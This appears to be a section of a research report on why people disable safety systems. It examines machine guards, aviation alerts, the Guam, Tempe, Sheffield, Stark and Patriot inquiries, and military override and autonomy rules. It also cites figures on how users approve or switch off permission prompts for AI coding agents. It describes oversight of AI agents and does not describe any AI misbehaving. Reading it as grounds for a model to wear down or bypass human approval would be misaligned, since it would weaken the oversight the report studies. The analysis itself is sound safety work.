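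Machine guards are a clearer case of people giving up protection for performance. A typical guard is a door with a switch that stops a lathe or milling machine when a worker opens the door. The German statutory accident insurers' federation, then called the HVBG, surveyed workplace safety specialists for *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2006). Their answers suggested that about 37% of protective devices on metalworking machines were defeated permanently or some of the time. The survey attributed roughly a quarter of machine accidents to defeated devices.

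The guard usually works correctly, stopping the machine when the door opens, but the worker wants to watch the cut, clear a chip or set up the next part while the machine is running. Fewer false trips wouldn't help with this, but a slow setup mode that is safe with the door open might. The 37% figure is an estimate from specialists' answers, not a count from inspections, and it includes both guards that workers defeated for one job and guards they defeated permanently.

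AI coding agents, which write and run code on a developer's computer, have a similar problem with permission prompts. The agent asks the user to approve or refuse certain actions, such as running a command, before it takes them. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them, because if only one request in 100 were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99%. Measuring inattention would require the approval rate for harmful requests alone.

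Users also turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong.

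Annoyance may explain part of this change, but growing trust would produce the same figures. Users who disliked the agent probably left before reaching 750 sessions, so those who remain are a selected group. Users can also interrupt the agent to prevent wasted work, so more interruptions don't show that they catch as many dangerous actions as they would through careful approval.

### Before and after a change in the alerts

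The best way to test whether annoyance makes people switch a system off would be to reduce its false alerts and see whether people use it more. Most published comparisons cover the reduction in false alerts but not whether use increased.

The terrain-warning data are typical. IATA's guidance attributes 98% of alerts for closing too fast on terrain to aircraft with older software or without satellite positioning or a corrected altitude reading. This suggests that the upgrades reduced these alerts, but the size of the effect depends on how many flights aircraft without the upgrades made. If they made 90% of the flights, their alert rate was about five times that of upgraded aircraft, and if they made half, it was 49 times. Neither IATA nor Bateman reports whether crews with upgraded equipment reacted faster or inhibited their alerts less.

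Airbus similarly offers one function that reduces the number of TCAS commands in congested airspace and another that helps crews fly the commands correctly. Each addresses a plausible cause of non-compliance. But if an airline installed both at the same time and compliance rose, it wouldn't know whether pilots trusted TCAS more or just had more help following its commands.

When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked vehicles at dealerships, it found lane-departure systems switched on in nearly nine out of ten, up from 51% in 2016. Over those years, manufacturers made many of the systems less irritating, for example by having them steer gently instead of beeping. The rise is consistent with the idea that drivers switch off systems that annoy them, but it could have other causes. The two checks covered different models and owners, drivers had become more familiar with the technology,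 and default settings may have changed.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that confining a coding agent to a restricted part of the computer cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. With fewer prompts, users might read each one more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that.

There is even less evidence on timed inhibits and automatic re-arming. The NTSB based its case for re-arming on memory research and the Togiak crash, not on a trial. The 2018 crash near Ketchikan didn't test the recommendations either, because the aircraft still had the old kind of switch and pilots still faced the old threshold.

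A trial in Alaska would be practical if operators recorded the position of the inhibit switch. Some aircraft could get a re-arming timer, others a lower threshold for daytime flight in good visibility, and the rest no change. Researchers could then compare how many minutes each group flew with alerts inhibited on the same routes. This would take months, whereas comparing crashes could take decades. The NTSB has repeatedly recommended that small commercial operators collect and analyse flight data, which would supply most of what the trial needs.

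### Missing reports and missing military data

In all these records, as with the low-level attacks described earlier, people switch systems off for reasons that also affect the danger. An Alaskan pilot inhibits his alerts because he is flying low, and a company that tolerates inhibition may also tolerate flying in bad weather, as Promech did. The bias can also make switching off look safer than it is. If drivers turn off lane warnings mainly on familiar roads in good weather, the cars without warnings may have fewer crashes per mile.

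Comparing flights at the same height, in the same weather and by the same operator would remove much of the problem, but the records seldom contain enough detail. Honeywell's warning units store the flight path from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it, along with the software version. Under a 1995 agreement with airlines and pilots' associations, they don't store the date or the aircraft's registration. The agreement probably made airlines more willing to share their data, but it prevents researchers from following one aircraft before and after an upgrade.

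Incident reports contain context but miss most events. In one year, British crews or airlines reported 41 "pull up" warnings, 28% of the about 145 implied by flight recorders. Crews have less reason to report warnings they consider false, and a reason not to report genuine ones they ignored. Accident inquiries, such as those into the crashes on Guam and in Tempe, can reconstruct why a system was off, but they cover only flights and drives that ended in accidents.

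Public military data are scarcer than any of these. Michalski and Drozdowski include a category for "military and other operations" and report that airline pilots generally complied better with TCAS than military, cargo and business pilots did. But their recordings come from European civil airspace, where military aircraft are mostly in transit and not in combat. There appears to be no public count of the hours that squadrons fly with Auto GCAS off or in "min" mode, in peacetime or in combat. Air forces could probably produce one from their own recordings, since the F-16's flight computer already stores data about the system's status. But they have a reason to keep it secret, because an enemy could use it to learn how low their pilots fly and how much risk they accept.

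## Inquiries into accidents and attacks

After a fatal accident or attack, investigators can often establish who reduced a safety layer's protection, when and why, which service records leave out. They can question witnesses, read the software settings and simulate what the layer would have done. In two well-documented cases, an airliner crash on Guam and a missile attack on an American frigate, people had silenced an alarm because it went off too often. Other cases had a different main reason, such as a warship's need to use its satellite link. In Iraq in 2003, an automatic air-defence system killed friendly airmen while it was switched on.

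### The altitude warning on Guam

On 6 August 1997 Korean Air Flight 801 flew into Nimitz Hill on Guam while approaching the airport at night in bad weather, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's radar system included a Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low so that they can radio its crew, but it gave no alert for Flight 801.

Investigators traced the silence to the software settings. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes it as "neither a fluke nor a malfunction". In March 1993, staff had prepared settings to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts by confining the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. If the system had previously covered the whole 55-mile circle, it kept less than 4% of that area, all of it over open sea. Staff at Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly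 agreed to use these settings until they found a better solution, but nobody documented the agreement.

The settings took effect in February 1995. That July, evaluators of the facility recorded that the warning was inhibited, but apparently no one restored it in response. They also wrote that a notice had gone out to pilots, but investigators couldn't find one. In April 1996 new software came into use with the same settings copied into it. The temporary measure had been in place for about two and a half years when Flight 801 crashed.

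The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that produced fewer nuisance alarms. Staff could probably have made much the same adjustment years earlier, but once the alarms stopped, nobody at Guam had a daily reminder to fix the problem.

Even after the adjustment, the system produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, if the warning had not been inhibited, controllers would have heard about 16,000 nuisance alarms over that period, compared with one known case of real danger. Controllers in the study by Wickens and colleagues coped well when up to 58% of alerts were false, but on Guam the share would have been over 99.9%.

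According to the findings reproduced by the FAA (2022), an alert would have left enough time for the tower controller to pass it on and for the crew to avoid the accident. But a controller who had already dismissed a dozen alarms that day might have been slow to act on another one, so it is hard to be sure what the warning would have achieved.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach, and the other two crew members' failure to check him. It listed the captain's fatigue, Korean Air's training and the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning as contributing factors. It also criticised the FAA for failing to manage the system.

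Other accounts describe the inhibition less clearly. The FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes it to "reliability concerns", and soon after the crash FlightGlobal reported a software error. Neither makes clear that the software did what staff had configured it to do. Guam is the clearest example here of nuisance activations leading people to give up protection. However, officials made that decision by changing a setting for the whole facility, and the controllers on duty that night may have had no say in it.

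### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official report is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a modified Volvo that had left the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but the investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report* confirms that neither was active at the time.

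Uber had switched off Volvo's systems whenever its own software was driving. Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber told investigators Volvo had designed the systems for a human driver and that they were incompatible with Uber's software. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* gives the more specific reason that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Both explanations concern compatibility rather than false trips by Volvo's braking.

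Uber separately restricted its own emergency braking to avoid false trips. When the software detected an imminent collision, a feature called "action suppression" held back hard braking for one second, in case the danger wasn't real. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a 45-mph road may be hit from behind. According to IEEE Spectrum, the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier path. Software that unstable could plausibly both miss real pedestrians and brake for nothing. Better tracking would have reduced both errors, while the pause reduced false braking but delayed the response to real danger.

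A car travelling at 43 mph covers about 19 metres during a one-second pause, so the software would have had to detect Herzberg that much earlier to keep the same protection. According to Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality*, which summarises the preliminary report, the software determined the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, estimated that braking for the full 1.3 seconds could have slowed the car from 43 to 24 mph. The same braking after a one-second pause would have slowed it by only about 4 mph.

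The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. An impact at 24 mph would have had less than 40% of the energy, giving her a better chance of surviving. Volvo's system might have avoided the crash entirely. The Daily Beast's *Uber Turned Off Braking System in Fatal 2018 Autonomous Driving Test* reports that investigators concluded the system would probably have prevented her death.

With both kinds of automatic braking restricted, protection depended on the operator in the driver's seat. But the software wasn't designed to alert her when it detected that emergency braking was needed, and she was looking at her phone. Uber had also cut the number of test operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that the team running the tests had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety staff. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that it also named Uber's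 "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor.

Each change might have been defensible if the other safeguards had remained in place. An engineer could reasonably suppress braking that might be a false alarm in a car with two attentive operators, or switch off Volvo's braking if Uber's own software could brake at once. Somebody had to check what protection remained after all the changes, and a formal safety plan would have been the obvious place to do so. After the crash, Uber changed the system so that Volvo's braking stayed on during automated driving, which suggests that the incompatibility was a solvable engineering problem.

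### HMS Sheffield and HMS Invincible

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine aircraft hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with an Exocet anti-ship missile, killing 20 of her crew. Sheffield was one of three destroyers screening the rest of the task force, and she carried a receiver that could detect the radar signals of an attacking aircraft or missile and warn her crew.

HMS Sheffield's receiver didn't pick up the attack, although another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, detected signs of it. According to the official statement in Hansard (1986), Sheffield's own satellite communications interfered with the receiver. The ship needed both the satellite link and the receiver, but when the crew sent messages over the link, the receiver was less able to detect signals. Nobody had switched the receiver off or complained about false alarms.

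The crew might have avoided the conflict by using high-frequency radio instead of the satellite link. A contributor to *HMS Sheffield*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, mentions a comment in the inquiry papers that the ship should have done so, but adds that high-frequency radio worked poorly in the South Atlantic and that another ship had reported the same difficulty. If so, the crew could protect the receiver only by accepting worse communications, and they may not have realised how much warning they were giving up by using the satellite link.

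False alarms mattered on the other ships. Hansard records that spurious radar contacts on previous days cast doubt on those reported on 4 May. In his memoir *One Hundred Days*, Admiral Sandy Woodward, the task force's commander, recounts that officers aboard the carrier HMS Invincible, which was coordinating the force's air defence, discounted Glasgow's report after a series of false ones. They kept their equipment on but didn't believe the warning, which is the cry-wolf effect that the laboratory experiments tried to produce.

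The interference and the false alarms probably made each other worse. If officers think a contact has only a 1-in-100 chance of being real, and an alert is ten times as likely in a real attack as in a quiet moment, one alert raises the odds from about 1 to 100 to about 1 to 10. A sceptical officer would still usually be right to doubt it. If a second ship's receiver also gives an alert, and its errors are independent, the odds rise to about even. Sheffield's receiver could have supplied that second alert. When an operator blocks a sensor on one ship, other ships lose a way of checking their own alarms.

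Even so, a working receiver might not have saved Sheffield. The full report of the board of inquiry, which the government kept secret for decades, describes the crew as "bored and a little frustrated by inactivity". The officer in charge of air defence had gone for a coffee, and his assistant was also out of the operations room. The warfare officer who remained failed to react to Glasgow's report, which the board put down partly to inexperience. Another alert might have persuaded him to act, but he might have failed to react to that too.

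Firing chaff promptly could have helped. Chaff is a cloud of metallic strips that draws radar-guided missiles away from a ship. The same forum contributor notes that it worked on other occasions when a task group knew it was under attack and fired it in time.

The minister also stated that this was the force's first experience of an air-launched Exocet attack and that not every ship fully appreciated the aircraft's tactics. The pilots flew beneath the radar's coverage and could be detected only briefly, so their aircraft could appear and vanish as a spurious echo typically does. Because the force had not faced such an attack before, officers had seen several false contacts of this type and no real ones.

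### The silenced alarm on USS Stark

Five years later, on 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocets at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq and Iran were at war, but the United States was not fighting either of them.

Stark also had a warning receiver, the SLQ-32, which showed threats on a screen and could sound an alarm. A New York Times article reprinted in Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that somebody had turned the sound off because its frequent beeps were bothersome. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* identifies that person as the main operator at the console. He said the missile alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. The screen stayed on, so an operator looking at it could still see a warning, but neither of the two operators saw one.

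This closely matches the chain from nuisance activations to lost protection. The operator's explanation warrants some caution, because he had missed two missiles and had a strong reason to blame the equipment. But he had also admitted to silencing an alarm, which did not obviously help his case, and F-16 pilots made the same complaint about their early ground warnings.

The alarm might not have sounded even if it had been on. The Naval Institute notes that the receiver's library of known threats may have been flawed or out of date. GAO's *Electronic Warfare* (1993), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Navy had approved production of the SLQ-32 before correcting problems found in its first operational tests. The Navy was deploying defective sets while it tried to fix them, and it didn't know which version each ship had. The report was written six years after the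 attack and covers the whole fleet, so it doesn't show what Stark's own set would have done. But defects like these could also produce frequent false alarms, in which case the same faults that made the alarm unreliable would have distracted the crew.

The time available was also short. According to the U.S. Navy (2018), whose investigation dates from June 1987, the fighter fired its first missile at about 2107 and it struck at about 2109. The receiver could recognise the missile only once the missile's radar was transmitting, probably late in its flight. Stark's chaff launchers weren't armed when the attack began, and a sailor needed about 45 seconds to go up on deck, arm them and come back. An alarm half a minute before impact would therefore have come too late to protect an unprepared ship from the first missile.

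Chaff might still have helped against the second missile, which arrived 20 to 30 seconds later. According to the Naval Institute, chaff could have been effective even if the crew had fired it very late, and the second missile caused the casualties. The Navy's report, however, states that the first missile didn't explode but did more damage than the second, because it carried burning propellant further into the ship.

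The silenced alarm was only one of several missed warnings. The officer in charge of the watch learned at 2102 that the fighter would pass within four nautical miles, and the receiver picked up its radar briefly locking onto the ship. A minute later a radar operator asked for permission to send a standard radio warning, and the officer told him to wait. At 2105 the fighter turned directly towards Stark, and nobody in the operations room noticed. Since the crew didn't react to these warnings, they might not have reacted to the alarm either.

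### The gun on standby

Stark's last defence was the Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun designed to shoot down missiles about a mile from the ship, but it was in standby throughout the attack. In automatic mode, the Phalanx is much like a runtime safety layer because it detects a threat and fires without human input.

The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, said in the Los Angeles Times article *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that he normally kept the Phalanx gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile. A false trip of this kind could kill a friendly helicopter crew.

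The Navy's investigation, however, found that nobody had put the gun in manual mode either. Sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* said that even in manual the gun's radar should have sounded an alarm in time for the crew to fire. Brindel's fear of false trips justifies choosing manual over automatic, but it can't explain standby, because manual mode would have avoided those trips while still giving the crew a warning and the option to fire.

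The investigation found several other reasons why the gun wasn't ready:

- Its operator had left for the toilet at 2050 without telling the officer in charge. A colleague sent somebody to look for him at 2104, but the missiles arrived first.
- The gun had intermittently failed a test, later traced to a badly connected wire. Brindel knew of the problem but didn't formally report it, because he had been told the gun worked in a special combat setting and a replacement part was on order.
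- The crew hadn't fired it for training or calibration since 22 March, eight weeks earlier. Some of them wrongly believed they could fire it only in areas approved for gunnery.

These look like neglect of a system that nobody expected to need, and have little to do with false alarms. Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day. The Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi missions of this kind in the previous nine months, in which Iraqi aircraft struck 40 ships but no American warship. Even if all 330 missions had come near an American warship, the record would have been compatible with an underlying rate of about one attack per 110 approaches, and most missions can't have come that close. As with the drivers who braked at 45 metres, a run of harmless approaches was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

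Another captain had drawn a different conclusion from the same circumstances three days earlier, when an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles of the destroyer USS Coontz. The crew requested identification by radio, turned the ship so that its weapons could fire, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The fighter never turned towards the ship. The crew had prepared to defend themselves without firing, which shows that commanders had choices besides automatic firing and standby.

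Putting the gun in automatic might not have saved Stark. The missiles approached from near the edge of the area the gun could cover, possibly inside its blind zone. The ship held the same course from the time its radar detected the fighter until the second missile hit, without turning to bring the gun to bear.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation blamed the ship's leadership. The Los Angeles Times article *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes its conclusion that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, also in the Los Angeles Times, describes the reply Brindel published after losing his command. He admitted deficiencies in the watch but argued that the radars and electronics had failed to perform as advertised. Both sides had reason to favor their own account, since the Navy had bought the equipment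 and Brindel had trained the crew. The GAO's findings give his complaint some support, but faulty equipment doesn't explain why nobody was at the gun console.

In July 1988, in the same waters, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The two disasters show how deadly either error can be when military and civilian aircraft share a small area.

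### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar and launches missiles at those it classifies as threats. Like the Phalanx, it protects people by acting quickly, and it can do so with little or no human involvement. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, published in 2004, traces the error through several steps:

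1. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had probably failed without warning its crew.
2. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent towards its base met them.
3. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic.
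4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In terms of the expected-cost rule, the designers had chosen a threshold that suited an enemy with many such missiles, but the Army used it against one whose air force barely flew. The inquiry also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

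In the next incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American F-16. The pilot mistakenly believed that an Iraqi missile battery was targeting him, so he fired at the radar and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. Pilots had reason to be nervous of friendly batteries by then, and friendly aircraft can attack a battery whose radar behaves like an enemy's.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders made it harder for batteries to fire by telling them to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April one battery detected what seemed to be an incoming ballistic missile. Its crew received an order to make the launchers ready, which meant to prepare to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. The track was false, and the missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant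 Nathan White.

Standby was a reasonable precaution, but it left the automatic mode on. The mode had no visible effect while the launchers couldn't fire. A crew that had practised switching from standby to readiness might have noticed that the order removed the last human decision. It would have been safer to change both settings together, so that someone still had to approve a launch once the launchers were ready.

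In automatic mode, the battery could respond quickly to ballistic missiles, which leave little time to decide, but it could also misclassify friendly aircraft and kill their pilots. Requiring human approval would have allowed more time for a false track to disappear, although a human made the decision to fire that killed the Tornado's crew. Standby protected friendly aircraft best but left the troops and bases the battery defended most exposed.

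The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight confirmed hits and one probable hit. Coalition aircraft had meanwhile flown about 41,000 sorties. If the nine missile engagements and the two lost aircraft each count as one activation, about 82% of activations were justified. That is a far higher share than for the terrain warnings on British airliners, but still too low for a system whose false trips kill people. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

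Operators can also trust an automatic system too much, so a campaign against switching off safety layers could do harm if it taught crews never to question them. Leaving on a system that pulls an aircraft away from a hillside is nearly always right, but an automatic system on a gun or missile battery also needs classification criteria that suit the enemy actually present.

### Comparing the causes

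The documented reasons differ even between two systems on the same vehicle:

| Case | Protection | Who reduced it | Documented reason | Likely effect at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, 1997 | Altitude warning for controllers | FAA staff | Nuisance alerts | Enough time to warn the crew, if controllers had reacted |
| Tempe, 2018: Volvo's braking | Automatic emergency braking | Uber | Incompatibility with Uber's system | Would probably have prevented the death |
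| Tempe, 2018: Uber's own braking | Emergency braking by the self-driving software | Uber's engineers | Expected false braking | A slower impact |
| HMS Sheffield, 1982 | Warning receiver | The crew, by using the satellite link | Need to communicate | An additional warning, which officers might have doubted |
| USS Stark, 1987: alarm | Sound of the missile warning | The operator | Frequent, distracting alarms | Uncertain, because the receiver may have missed the missiles |
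| USS Stark, 1987: gun | Automatic or manual close-in defence | The captain and the watch | Fear of hitting friendly aircraft, which doesn't explain standby | Possible defence, limited by the gun's blind zone |
| Patriot, before the Tornado's loss | Automatic classification and fast launch | Nobody | None | The system was active, and its error was the danger |
| Patriot, before the F/A-18's loss | Launchers on standby, with automatic mode still set | Commanders | Friendly-fire deaths | Human approval might have stopped the launch |

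HMS Invincible doesn't appear in the table because her officers discounted a report without changing any equipment.

One way to separate nuisance from the other causes is to ask whether people would still have reduced the protection if the monitor had detected every danger and never given a false alarm. On Guam they almost certainly wouldn't have. The operator on Stark would have had no beeps to silence, and Uber would have had no reason to delay its own braking. These are the three cases in which false trips, or the fear of them, best explain the lost protection.

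Even a perfect receiver wouldn't have helped Sheffield, because the satellite link would still have drowned it out. Volvo's radars would still have interfered with Uber's sensors even if the braking system's detection had been perfect. Engineers would have had to separate the frequencies or schedule the transmissions so that both systems could work. Fear of false trips may explain why Stark's captain preferred to keep the gun in manual, since a perfect gun could have stayed in automatic. But even a perfect gun would have been left in standby, because its console was unattended and a fault had been neglected.

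It is hard to find a case here where a layer reduced performance in the strict sense, by forbidding safe actions that people wanted to take. Uber comes closest, because braking for false detections would have made its cars jerky and slow. Pure performance loss may be more common where a layer physically limits what a machine can do, as with the 4-G limit in the VISTA tests or the guards on metalworking machines. Most of the layers in these inquiries only gave warnings or fired at something else, so they didn't restrict the crew's own manoeuvres.

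Poor training or preparation contributed in nearly every case. Stark's crew misunderstood when they could fire their gun, Sheffield's warfare officer was inexperienced, and the Patriot crew had practised against generic threats. But inquiries may overstate this factor. Investigators can nearly always find something someone hadn't practised, and they seldom check whether similar crews that had no accident were better prepared.

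The combat cases had different causes, and they don't show that war simply makes people impatient with safety. Before the attack on Sheffield, wartime conditions produced false contacts that made officers sceptical. Stark's crew treated their patrol as a peacetime one and left their defences unready because they didn't expect an attack. Commanders reduced the Patriots' automation during a war to protect friendly aircraft. The decision on Guam, which fits the nuisance explanation best, had nothing to do with combat.

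### Why inquiries cannot give a rate

Inquiries begin after harm has occurred, so they miss most of the occasions when people switched a safety layer off and most of the false trips that gave them a reason to. No one investigates when a controller silences an alarm for two years and no aircraft flies too low, or when a false alarm distracts a crew for ten seconds without further consequences.

Suppose 1,000 crews have the same irritating alarm and, over a few years, three have fatal accidents with it off. Perhaps 300 crews had switched it off and each had a 1% chance of an accident, or perhaps only 30 had and each had a 10% chance because they were doing something much more dangerous. Investigators would open three inquiries either way and could write almost identical reports. But in the first case the alarm annoys nearly a third of its users and needs to be redesigned, while in the second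 a small group of crews needs attention.

A list of cases chosen because a safety layer was off is even more selective. It leaves out accidents in which the layer was on and failed, and those in which somebody had good reason to switch it off. The crash near Ketchikan, described earlier, became prominent partly because the alerts were inhibited, and a similar crash with the alerts on would have drawn less attention.

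Inquiries also tend to miss the harm from leaving a bad alarm on. If the warning on Guam had stayed active and one of its thousands of nuisance alarms had distracted a controller from two converging aircraft, investigators might have blamed the controller's inattention. Accident reports therefore show the harm from silencing an alarm more clearly than the harm from leaving it on. Weapons are an exception, because a false engagement leaves wreckage and prompts an inquiry, as in the Patriot cases.

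Inquiries into the military cases are also limited by what governments release. The Navy published its investigation of Stark with the opinions and many technical findings removed. The British fleet commander's 55-page minute on the loss of Sheffield, catalogued as the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, stayed classified until September 2017. Governments censor details about warning receivers and weapon modes because they are useful to an enemy, but those details are needed to establish why a safety layer wasn't working. According to the Naval Institute, the Navy cross-examined everyone involved in the Stark case, while a congressional committee conducting a separate inquiry interviewed only enlisted sailors.

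Investigators can sometimes better estimate how common a fault is by inspecting systems that haven't been in an accident. After the Guam crash, the FAA inspected 191 of its other altitude warnings and found errors at three other American airports, or about one in 64, according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB's chronology says staff at Fayetteville, North Carolina, hadn't adapted the settings to a new radar. Test flights at 23 sites also found a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was inhibited. The FAA had never required anyone to check the warning when a new radar was commissioned.

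These checks covered sites with and without accidents, so they show better than any single inquiry how common such faults were. They also suggest that deliberately silencing the warnings at a whole facility was unusual, at least in the FAA's system in 1997. But the three errors may not have been attempts to avoid nuisance alarms, and the inspectors didn't count controllers who left the warning on and ignored it. The warnings at Aspen and Palm Springs were on and produced many alarms, so the FAA sent help to reduce them.

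## Military rules on bypassing safety systems, and practice in current wars

The people who silenced the warnings on Guam and aboard USS Stark were improvising, but armed forces also plan for bypasses by building override switches into equipment and writing rules about who may waive a safeguard. In 2025 and 2026 American officials weakened some of these safeguards and sped up others. It is much harder to establish whether crews in current wars switch off safety layers more often, because most of the evidence comes from journalists and unnamed soldiers.

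### Battleshort

A *battleshort* is a switch that keeps equipment running when its protective devices would otherwise shut it down. The name comes from the practice of bridging, or "shorting", fuses before a battle. The Department of Defense's *General Guidelines for Electronic Equipment* (2007), a handbook for designers, describes a battleshort as a way to bypass the interlocks on equipment that must not stop during combat. An interlock is an automatic switch that cuts the power, for example when somebody opens an access cover. NATO's definition also includes bypassing protection against overheating and overloaded circuits.

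If the motor that turns a ship's gun overheats during an air attack, the protective trip saves the motor but stops the gun immediately. If the crew overrides the trip, the motor may burn out, though perhaps not until the attack is over. Suppose losing the ship is 1,000 times as bad as losing the motor, and overriding the trip destroys the motor half the time. The average loss from overriding is then half a motor, so it is worth doing if a stopped gun would raise the chance of losing the ship by more than 1 in 2,000. A ship under missile attack easily meets that condition, but a crew in a friendly port should leave the trip working because the ship doesn't meet it there.

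The argument fails if the fault could sink the ship, for example by starting a fire next to the ammunition. The handbook therefore advises designers not to let a battleshort bypass interlocks that protect against catastrophic faults. It also recommends a warning light clearly visible to the operators and an audible alarm. The crew can silence the alarm by hand, but it should reset automatically.

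Other interlocks protect people from the equipment. Where opening a cover exposes more than 500 volts, the handbook recommends an interlock that nobody can bypass. All of this is advice, and the handbook's first pages state that a contractor doesn't have to comply even if a contract cites it as a requirement.

Battleshort is a poor precedent for switching off a system like Auto GCAS. A motor trip protects a motor, which a captain can accept losing, whereas Auto GCAS protects the pilot and the aircraft. A commander who wants it off has to show that its interruptions threaten something more important than both, or make losing both more likely. A fly-up could do the latter, for example, by lifting the jet into the path of a missile.

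### Who may accept a risk

Under the Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers reduce hazards as far as they can, then rate the remaining risk as high, serious, medium or low, based on its severity and probability. An official must formally accept that risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the acquisition rules that went with the standard's 2012 edition, the head of acquisition for a military service accepts high risks, a program executive officer accepts serious ones, and a program manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the equipment's users must agree to any high or serious risk.

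Removing a safety layer can change who has to accept the risk. For example, a hazard that could kill the crew counts as a serious risk if its probability is "remote" and a high risk if it is "probable". If removing the layer raises the probability from remote to probable, the service's head of acquisition has to accept the risk instead of a program executive officer.

This process governs how the Pentagon designs and buys equipment, so it doesn't apply to a pilot who turns the layer off in flight. Operational commanders accept risks under separate rules. An official may therefore accept the risk of an aircraft on the assumption that its layer will be on, and never learn that a squadron flies with it off.

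### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets out an additional procedure for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input once activated. Unless an exemption applies, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before troops receive it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

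The exemptions are broad. They cover weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries would probably qualify, even though Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. Exempting defensive weapons makes some sense, because incoming missiles can arrive before anyone has time to approve each shot. But it means the review doesn't cover some of the weapons with the worst record of false trips.

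Parts of the directive effectively require a runtime safety layer. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. Commanders must use each weapon consistently with its design and testing. They also must go through the senior review before modifying an exempt weapon so that it no longer fits the exemption. A crew that altered a defensive gun so that the operator could no longer stop it would break this rule.

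Under the directive's definition of "failure", designers must reduce unintended attacks to an acceptable level, rather than the lowest possible one, while still meeting the mission's objectives, so they can't avoid such attacks by making a weapon that never fires. The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft. Its rules mainly concern choosing and attacking targets, so an F-16 pilot's decision to turn off Auto GCAS presumably falls under the Air Force's flying rules.

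### The waiver for urgent military need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A commander in the field can't request the waiver directly, because the request must come from the vice chairman or one of the three under secretaries.

The waiver removes the two rounds of approval and the checks that go with them. The directive's testing rules are in a different section and still apply, as does the requirement for a legal review, but the senior officials no longer have to confirm that the testing took place. The directive doesn't define "urgent military need", set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to review it later.

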